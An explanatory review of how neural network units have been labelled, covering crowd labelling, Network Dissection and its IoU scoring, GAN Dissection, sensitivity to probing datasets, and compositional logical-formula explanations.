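# How neural network units have been labelled, from Network Dissection to explanations written by language models

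## What it means to label a unit

Labelling a unit of a neural network means describing in words what one small part of the network responds to, for example "airplanes" or "words about computer networks". The work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training on data repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network, and no programmer decides what any single part will do. Anyone with access to the network can follow its arithmetic exactly and still not know what the arithmetic is for. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives this as a reason why failures are hard to diagnose and why nobody can easily certify that a model is safe. People wrote the first labels by hand in the mid-2010s. Automatic methods followed from 2017, and by 2023 language models were writing labels for the units of other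 language models.

### Units and activations

A unit is any part of a network that gives a single number, called its activation, in response to an input. The units in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) include single neurons, single channels of an image network, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activity into simpler components.

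Most of the early work concerned convolutional networks, which process images through a stack of layers. A unit in a convolutional layer is a small filter that the network applies at every position of the picture. This produces a grid of activations that shows where in the picture the unit responded. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 grid. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives an example from a larger network, VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its unit 150 locates airplanes, although the training data had no labels for objects.

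A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit gives one activation for each token. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) uses "neuron" for any single dimension of any component's output, so each layer block of BERT base, a much-studied text model, has 768 neurons. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use the word only for the intermediate values inside the feed-forward part of a layer. Under either definition, a researcher sees a list of tokens with a number beside each. One list in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024), on a scale from 0 to 10, has "networks" at 6, "Internet" and "telecommunications" at 4, "information" at 2, and "systems", "infrastructures" and "the" at 0. A language model labelled it "Terminologies related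 to computer networks".

To label a unit, researchers have to run a collection of images or texts, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the unit's activations. There can be hundreds of thousands of these, so researchers usually look only at the inputs that activated the unit most, called its top-activating examples. Both steps limit what the label can describe. If the dataset contains only empty rooms, a unit that responds to dogs will seem to respond to something else or to nothing at all. The top-activating examples may also leave out inputs to which the unit responds only moderately.

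### What a label claims

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to the concept the label names. This strong claim makes the label testable. Someone who has the label but not the network can predict whether the unit will be active on a new input by deciding whether the label describes that input. The label fails if the unit is active on an input it doesn't describe, or inactive on one it does.

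Counting these failures requires a decision about when a unit is "active". A common choice is a cut-off, such as the highest 5 percent of its activations. Let A be the set of inputs in the probing dataset on which the unit is active, and C the set of inputs that the label describes. The three measures that come up most often are then:

- Recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of the unit's active inputs that the label covers. Low recall means that the label misses part of what the unit does.
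- Precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the inputs matching the label on which the unit is active. Low precision means that the label is too broad.
- Intersection over union, or IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, the overlap of the two sets divided by everything in either. Both kinds of failure lower it.

Correlation keeps the difference between an activation of 2 and one of 6, which a cut-off discards. The label has to yield a predicted activation cᵢ for every input, which can be just 0 or 1, and the researcher compares it with the true activation aᵢ. The correlation is the average of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) over all inputs, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, where ā and c̄ are the means. It is 1 when predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them.

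All these definitions treat the activation as the ground truth and the label as the prediction. One can also reverse the roles and measure how well the unit detects the concept. This swaps precision and recall, and published figures use both conventions.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to show why the choice of measure matters, and they went on to build tests of scoring methods from it. The probing dataset has six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the first three, so "pet" is the right label. The table gives the paper's scores for four candidate labels and adds the correlation, calculated from the same six pictures.

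| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. Recall alone cannot rule out a label for being too broad, and even "picture" would score perfectly. Precision does not penalise labels that are too narrow. The unit is active on every dog and every cat, so "dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision, although each leaves out part of what the unit does. "Pet" scores highest on both IoU and correlation. Correlation is undefined for "animal", because it predicts the same value for every picture.

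Real units rarely come close to such scores. The airplane unit in VGG-16, for example, had an IoU of 9.0 percent, measured pixel by pixel against outlines of airplanes in the test photographs.

### Polysemantic units

A single word describes the pet unit, but many units respond to things that no single word covers. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when these things seem unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is an early source for the idea. The best-known case is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

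A unit that responds to several concepts behaves like an "or" between them. Suppose that cat faces and cars activate it equally often. The label "cat faces" then has perfect precision but a recall of one half, because it misses the cars. If cat faces excite the unit more strongly than cars do, its top-activating examples will all be cat faces, and recall computed on those examples alone will be 1.

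Studies differ on how much of a neuron's effect comes from activations below its highest ones. In 2024 Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that its lower activations often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a large language model exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the first concerns image networks and because 3 percent of a large dataset is far more than the few dozen examples a person inspects.

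Researchers also disagree about how common polysemantic units are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the early evidence, some of it Cammarata's own, was misread. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata adds that the share depends on how far down the activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. Tigges and colleagues make the same point about what counts as a single concept, but still regard some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) accept that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but find that it contributes two unrelated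 concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding supports reading a neuron by its effects, but it helps less with a label in the sense of Huang and colleagues, which has to cover whatever makes the neuron fire.

### Labelling by hand

Before programs wrote labels, researchers collected the images that activated a unit most strongly and named what those images had in common. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) turned this practice into a systematic procedure. It compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

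They first had to work out which of the many things in a photograph activated the unit, since a viewer cannot tell by looking. They covered patches of 11 by 11 pixels at different positions, making about 5,000 altered copies of each picture, and recorded how much the activation changed each time. From this they estimated the size of the region each unit responds to, and used the estimate to cut out the relevant part of each picture.

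They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them the 60 cut-outs that activated a unit most strongly. The workers named the common theme in their own words, since a fixed list of terms might have excluded interesting answers. They also marked the images that did not fit and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from lowest to highest: simple elements and colours, textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, and whole scenes. As a check on careless work, each set included three images for which the unit's score was strongly negative, and workers could not submit until they had marked these as misfits.

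For around 60 percent of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. Units in early layers tended to respond to colours and simple elements, and those in later layers to objects and scenes. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer of the scene network, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, while 115 detected no object. Each lamp unit preferred a particular type of lamp, although the network had never been taught what a lamp was. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

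Zhou and colleagues called the share of images that fit the label "precision". By the definitions above it is recall, because every image the workers saw came from the unit's active set. Oikarinen and colleagues point to cost as a main reason why crowd studies measure only recall. Recall requires human judgements only on the active inputs, while precision requires somebody to find the concept wherever else it occurs in the dataset.

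*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examines what a high score of this kind can leave out. One AlexNet unit had Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images, a precision of 0.98, which made it a butterfly detector by the earlier standard. But the dataset held 1,241 Monarch images, so recall was only 0.05, and 72 of those images did not activate the unit at all. With the cut-off at 60 images, no unit could have had higher recall. Gale and colleagues' other cut-off, lowered to the point that best separated butterflies from everything else, is more informative. Recall rose to at least 0.82, but more than 99 percent of the images above the cut-off showed something other than a Monarch, so precision fell below 0.01. No cut-off they examined gave both high precision and high recall. They concluded that the unit responds to some unknown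 feature that Monarchs have more often than other things do.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their object units beyond the top 60 images, on a database of 8,220 photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. They measured how well each unit picked out its object, and many did well. But someone still had to match the workers' free wording to the database's categories by hand.

Labour was the larger obstacle. This design has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers and another 8,192 in the two fully connected layers after them, and the labelling has to be redone for each new network, or for the same one trained on other data. In a separate study by Gale and colleagues, volunteers judged 3,299 panels of computer-generated images, each panel made to excite one unit. Five or six people judged each panel, making about 17,000 judgements in all. The panels covered only the last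 convolutional layer, nearly all of the output layer and half of the first fully connected layer. People also did not always agree on labels. For *Network Dissection* in 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues showed raters the hand-written labels for the 1,376 convolutional units, and the raters accepted 882 of them. Bau and colleagues also objected that visualisation methods turn a network into "images which themselves must be interpreted", and they set out to match units with labels without a person in between.

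## 2017: Network Dissection labels units by overlap with segmented concepts

Network Dissection uses pictures in which people have already outlined and named what is there. Bau and colleagues' program runs these pictures through a network, finds the regions where a unit is most active, and measures how much they overlap with the outlines of each named concept. It then labels the unit with the best-matching concept. Once the outlines exist, nobody has to inspect a unit to label it, and units from different networks are scored on the same scale.

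### The Broden dataset

The outlines come from five earlier datasets. Bau and colleagues merged them into one called Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", with 63,305 images. Each concept in a picture has a concept mask, which is a map of the pixels that belong to it. There are six kinds of concept:

| Kind | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 | ADE |
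| Objects | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Object parts | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Textures | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 | Computed from the pixels |

To build its list of concepts, Network Dissection merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least 10 images. A pixel can belong to several concepts, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture concepts apply to whole images, so the mask for "bedroom" covers the entire image.

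The table adds up to 1,376 concepts, but the paper speaks of 1,197 segmentation tasks, perhaps because some words appear under more than one kind. (AlexNet also has 1,376 convolutional units, which is a coincidence.)

### From activations to a label

The program takes each unit through six steps:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's grid of activations.
2. It sets a threshold T for the unit, so that 0.5 percent of all locations in all images have an activation above T.
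3. It enlarges each grid to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
4. It marks every pixel where the enlarged activation is at least T. For an image x, this gives the unit's own mask, M(x).
5. For every concept c, with concept mask L(x), it computes IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|, where the sums run over images.
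6. It keeps the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

The sums in step 5 include only images with at least one labelled concept of the same kind as c. Otherwise, a dog unit's score would fall when it responded to a dog in the background of a texture photograph, where nobody had outlined objects.

On Broden, a unit with a 13 by 13 grid has about 10.7 million activations, of which about 53,000, or half a percent, pass the threshold. This is a far larger sample than the 60 cut-outs that workers saw in the 2014 study, but the program discards the other 99.5 percent of activations. It also treats an activation just above the threshold the same as the highest one, which Oikarinen and Weng list among the method's drawbacks.

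Bau and colleagues reported that 81 of the 256 units in conv5, the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, passed the IoU threshold of 0.04. The other 175 units did not pass it for any concept in Broden. The 81 included a car unit with an IoU of 0.13 and two mountain units with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. The 81 units had only 40 different labels between them, and Bau and colleagues use this count, which they call the number of unique detectors, to measure how interpretable a layer is.

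Step 6 keeps only one concept even if several pass 0.04, so a label can leave out part of what a unit does. Bau and colleagues show two such units from GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Unit 225 is labelled a dog detector, with an IoU of 0.152, but it also responds to horses. Unit 759 is labelled an airplane detector, with an IoU of 0.144, but it also responds to white ellipsoids. In 2020, researchers began combining Broden's concepts into logical formulas to describe units like these.

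### How high a score can go

An IoU of 0.13 looks poor for a car detector, but the fixed threshold keeps many scores low whatever the unit does. Let m be the share of all pixels in the unit's mask and p the share in the concept mask. The overlap of the two cannot be larger than the smaller mask, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(m, p) / max(m, p).

Step 2 fixes m, the fraction of pixels in a unit's mask, at about 0.005. If a concept covers 5 percent of pixels, its IoU with any unit is at most 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.10. A unit reaches this ceiling when its mask lies entirely inside the concept, and even then the mask fills only a tenth of the concept. If a concept covers more than 12.5 percent of pixels, the ceiling drops below 0.04 and no unit can count as its detector. The same is true if a concept covers less than 0.02 percent of pixels.

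This arithmetic assumes that both shares are measured over the same images. They may not be in Network Dissection, because the threshold comes from the whole dataset and the IoU only from images with labels of the same kind as the concept. If all of a unit's strong activations fell in a tenth of the images, and only those images had texture labels, its mask would cover 5 percent of their area and the ceiling for textures would be ten times as high. The assumption holds for colours, since nearly every pixel has a colour name, so a colour that fills more than an eighth of Broden can never count as a unit's label.

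Under the same assumption, if a unit's mask fell on pixels at random, its expected overlap with a concept would be mp and the IoU about mp / (m + p − mp), which is never more than 0.005. The 0.04 cut-off is therefore at least eight times the IoU expected by chance. It is still lenient in absolute terms, because when the unit's mask and the concept are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that about 92 percent of the mask lies outside the concept.

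*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a 2023 critique, calls the method "impressive in its story but not in its details". Even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. As many as 37 units share the label "airplane". The ceiling explains some of the low scores, but not why so many units match nothing, since most objects and parts are small enough to pass the cut-off.

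A looser threshold would raise the maximum overlap possible for large concepts, but it would also change the labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, tried thresholds from 0.25 to 4 percent. As the threshold loosened, more units got colour and texture labels. A unit that responded selectively to paintings and another that responded selectively to horses were both labelled "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5 percent because it brought out the more specific concepts.

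*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also reports that colour labels become more common and object labels less common when the threshold is lowered. A lower threshold produces a larger mask, which naturally fits larger concepts, but the mix of labels also differed between equally wide ranges of high and low activation. The paper attributes this to units responding to different concepts at different levels of activation. If so, a Network Dissection label describes a unit's strongest responses and may be wrong about its weaker ones.

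### How people rated the labels

To check the program's labels, Bau and colleagues compared them with labels that people had already written by hand for units in an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for a unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The comparison covered the 882 units whose hand-written labels raters had already accepted. A second group of raters judged those labels again, and raters also judged the program's labels. The raters did not know which labels came from the program.

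| Layer | Units in the comparison | Hand-written labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program came closest to human performance in the last layer, conv5, where most units respond to objects. In conv1 it had the right words for only a minority of units, because Broden has few names for simple colours and patterns. The results in conv5 also depended on the kind of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75 percent of the program's labels for object units, compared with 90 percent of the hand-written ones. For texture units, they accepted only 39 percent of the program's labels, compared with 96 percent of the hand-written ones. The program did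 slightly better than people on scene units, with 86 percent against 81.

These percentages measure agreement with a unit's 15 top-activating images, so, as in the earlier crowd studies, they cannot show when a label is too broad. The program's IoU penalises broad labels, so it was stricter in this respect than the human check on it. IoU also passed tests that Oikarinen and colleagues later designed for scoring methods.

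### Comparing networks and rotating their units

Bau and colleagues ranked the last convolutional layers of several image classifiers by number of unique detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version added DenseNet, which ranked between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it.

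Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours large networks. ResNet-152 has more chances to match a concept than AlexNet because its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, while AlexNet's has 256. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

Training also affected which detectors a network had. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or matching pictures with sounds, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never saw colour in its input. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but sharply reduced the number of detectors, so a more accurate network did not necessarily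 have more labelled units.

Labelling single units assumes that they are the right things to label, but an earlier study had found that random mixtures of units were just as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units of conv5 in AlexNet, which replaced each unit with a random weighted mixture of all 256. The rotation lost no information, since later layers could undo it, but the rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. Single units matched human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures did, which gave researchers a reason to label them individually.

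### Image generators and the removal of units

A high IoU shows that a unit is active where a concept appears, but not that the network uses the unit for anything connected with the concept. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether generative adversarial networks (GANs) use their units in this way. They studied the generator, the part of a GAN that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, such as one of a kitchen or a church. The generator's units are active before the picture exists, so switching one off can change what appears in it.

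Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's fixed annotations with a segmentation model, a second network trained to mark which pixels belong to which concept, because people cannot outline objects in images that a network has yet to generate. They also replaced the fixed threshold with one chosen for each pair of unit and concept, at which the unit's mask and the concept mask shared the most information relative to the total information in both. The unit's mask could now grow to fit a large concept, which removed the 2017 method's limit on IoU. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewing angle.

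To test what units do, Bau and colleagues set the units' activations to zero or to a high value and measured how many pixels of a concept disappeared or appeared. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Activating units that produce doors could add a door to a building, in a matching style, but not to the sky or a tree, evidently because later layers suppressed doors where they didn't belong.

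Some units produced visible flaws in the pictures. Bau and colleagues found 20 of these units in about 10 minutes by looking at the ten images that most activated each unit. Switching off the 20 units improved a standard measure of the distance between generated and real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

They also compared the program's labels with human ones for the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the workers used the same word. The program gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and raters accepted 149 of those labels. Workers had seen only the 20 top-activating images for each unit, whereas the program used 1,000. Raters rejected the label "ceiling" for one unit whose top images highlighted mostly sofas, although over the whole sample the unit was more often active on ceilings.

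People saw a clear meaning in the other 47 units, but the program gave them no confident label, in some cases because the segmentation model had no category for it. One unit responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The segmentation model could also make mistakes, such as finding "sky" and "ground" in bedrooms on distorted pictures from an older GAN, and Bau and colleagues had to exclude the units that produced the least realistic images.

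*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) returned to image classifiers and kept the segmentation model. It compares units with 1,825 concepts and sets the threshold at the top 1 percent of activations. The fixed threshold again caps the score, but at twice the earlier level, so a concept can cover up to 25 percent of pixels before a score of 0.04 becomes impossible. The masks are less reliable than human outlines, since the segmentation model reaches an average IoU of only 23.4 percent on objects. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

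The airplane unit in this layer was much better at detecting whether a picture showed an airplane than at matching the airplane's outline. Bau and colleagues tested detection on ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs, by checking whether the unit's highest activation in each picture passed a single cut-off. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

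Morcos and colleagues had found that units selective for one class mattered no more to a classifier's overall accuracy than other units did. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) re-examined this result. Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class, so the 2020 study removed units and measured each class separately. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing them lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, although accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7 percent.

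These results show that a class depends on a few units, but they support the labels only indirectly. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and then found that the labels made sense for a ski resort. They tested labels more directly in a generator of church pictures, where they chose units by label. When they switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The units affected the pictures as their labels implied, though nearly half of the tree area remained and must have come from other units.

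### When the probing dataset changes

None of these extensions let the program find a concept outside its list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit scores badly if it responds to something that people would recognise but Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues add "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name. They also describe concepts too narrow for the list. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with "chair" and might not count as a detector.

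A confident but wrong label is worse than a low score, which at least shows that something is missing. Such a label can arise because the program always picks the best match among the concepts and images it has. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the labels depend on the probing dataset. They used the same method to label the units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet18, trained on 365 kinds of scene, twice, first with ADE20k (19,733 images) and then with Pascal (10,103 images), which are both parts of Broden.

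In both runs, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off. About half of them received very different labels in the two runs (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix, which lists every unit). For example, unit 239 was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and "horse" on Pascal (0.171), and unit 257 was labelled "tent" (0.042) and "bus" (0.279). Some of the other units' labels differed only in wording, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

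Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. Pictures with the same scene name also look different. A Pascal bedroom is often a close view of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room. The datasets' lists of concepts also differ, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the images from that of the vocabulary.

Polysemantic units could also explain the changes. If a unit responded to both pool tables and horses, each dataset might reveal only one of those responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both concepts. But IoU depends on how common a concept is, which weakens this evidence. In a dataset with very few horses, a unit could be active on every one of them and still score below 0.04, because horses would make up only a small part of its mask. Under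 either explanation, someone who has only one of the two labels faces the same practical problem.

They advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure this, they retrained only the network's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer agreed with the original in 75.7 percent of cases on ADE20k and 63.7 percent on Pascal, so neither dataset was a close substitute for the training data.

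Much smaller changes to the images can also alter labels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise, too faint to see, to the Broden images. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, about 6 percent of labels changed at a noise level of 0.02, and about 18 percent at 0.05. Two groups of layers earlier in the network, fewer than 1 percent changed even at 0.05.

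Deliberate changes had a far larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues changed the labels of more than 80 percent of units in the later layers by altering less than 10 percent of the images. They changed one unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of about 63,000 images. A developer who supplies the probing dataset could therefore mislead an auditor about what a network's units do. The labelling method is only partly at fault, because the experiment also shows how easily altered pixels change the units' activations.

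By contrast, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, found Network Dissection fairly stable. They drew 100 random resamples of a single probing dataset and labelled units of a ResNet-50 on each. The labels varied less than those of CLIP-Dissect, a later method that does not use outlines, which Yan and colleagues suggest may be because Network Dissection uses information about location. The two results are compatible because resampling tests whether a label depends on which images were drawn from a collection, but every resample has roughly the same share of dogs and the same list of concepts.

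Yan and colleagues also bounded the error in a measured IoU. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of independent inputs on which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. For n = 1,000 and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 0.043, slightly more than the cut-off for a detector. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. But n can be small for rare concepts, and the average scene concept in Broden has only 38 images.

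The 2020 version of Network Dissection used a segmentation model, which can annotate any photograph, so Bau and colleagues could probe the scene classifier with 36,500 held-out images from the same collection as its training data. This removed the mismatch between probing and training images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues later recommended, but the labels still had to come from the segmentation model's list of concepts.

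## 2020: Logical formulas in place of single concepts

Network Dissection gives a unit one concept even when several pass its cut-off. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single concept with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They kept Broden's concept masks, the top 0.5 percent threshold and the IoU score. A formula can list the unrelated things a polysemantic unit responds to, and it can narrow a concept that is too broad.

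### Building a formula by beam search

Each operator works on concept masks pixel by pixel. "A OR B" covers the pixels that belong to either concept, "A AND B" those that belong to both, and "A AND NOT B" those that belong to A but not to B. The result is another mask, so the program can compute its IoU with the unit's mask as it does for a single concept.

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts. Chaining just three of them from left to right gives about 12 billion formulas, far too many to try. They therefore used beam search, which carries forward only the best few candidates at each step:

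1. The program computes the IoU of every single concept and keeps the ten best.
2. It joins each of the ten to every concept with each operator, which makes about 33,000 formulas.
3. It computes the IoU of these formulas and again keeps the ten best.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum length, counted in concepts, and returns the formula with the highest IoU.

At a maximum length of one, the search returns the Network Dissection label.

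Unit 106 in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes has the Network Dissection label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula, "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", raises the IoU to 0.12. The ten-concept formula adds batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, excludes football fields and railings, and reaches an IoU of 0.17. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

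Adding a concept to a label with OR raises the IoU if enough of the concept's new pixels fall inside the unit's mask. Let I be the current overlap between label and unit, and U their union. If the concept adds a pixels inside the mask and b pixels outside it, the new IoU is (I + a) / (U + b), because the a pixels were already part of the union. This is higher than I / U whenever a / b > I / U. For the bullring unit at an IoU of 0.05, more than one in 21 of the new pixels must fall inside the mask. At 0.12, the requirement is about one in nine. Both are well above the one in 200 expected by chance, but a concept can still enter the formula when most of its area lies outside the unit's mask.

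### What the formulas described

Mu and Andreas labelled all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. The table lists five of these units with Mu and Andreas's summary of each.

| Unit | Best single concept | Best formula of three | IoU at lengths 1, 3 and 10 | Summary by Mu and Andreas |
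|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring | bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court | 0.05, 0.12, 0.17 | Sports fields |
| 7 | vineyard | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.127, 0.133 | Fields of plants |
| 21 | bookcase | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063, 0.098, 0.116 | Polysemantic: bookcases, fire stations |
| 24 | fireplace | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053, 0.058, 0.060 | Polysemantic: beds, fireplaces, other |
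| 32 | red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 | Red things |

They then inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas. They judged 88 units (69 percent) to have learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31 percent) to be polysemantic. In 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were related, as with towers or bathrooms. Another 10 narrowed a concept, for example from water to water that is not blue.

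The remaining 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate, and Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects them. The program supplied the three names, but a person had to look at the pictures to see what they had in common, and Network Dissection had been designed to make such human inspection unnecessary.

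If nobody had noticed the rails, the unit would have counted as polysemantic. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a general reason for this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a unit form a concept whether or not it has a name. By this definition, a unit is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people can name, and the 31 percent figure depends partly on what two researchers could put into words.

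Formulas also separated units that had shared a label. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 units and "house" for 12. Only 42 percent of the single-concept labels occurred just once, compared with 97 percent of the formulas of length three. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are specialised, but with billions of formulas available, even two units with nearly the same function would seldom get the same one.

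### Sentence pairs and the model's accuracy

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a text model trained on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They probed the 1,024 units of the model's penultimate layer with 10,000 sentence pairs.

The concepts were simple properties of a sentence pair: whether a given part of speech or any one of 2,000 common words appeared in the premise or in the hypothesis, and how many words the two sentences shared. An extra operator, NEIGHBORS, stood for the five words closest in meaning to a given word. A unit counted as active whenever its activation was above zero, so these labels did not depend on the top 0.5 percent of activations. The analysis left out units that were active on fewer than 500 pairs.

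Many units followed crude rules. One responded when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and pushed the model towards "contradiction". Another responded when the hypothesis contained words such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and also favoured "contradiction". A third responded when the premise and hypothesis shared most of their words, and favoured "implies". Researchers had already found that models for this task rely on such shortcuts, and the formulas made it possible to locate them in individual units.

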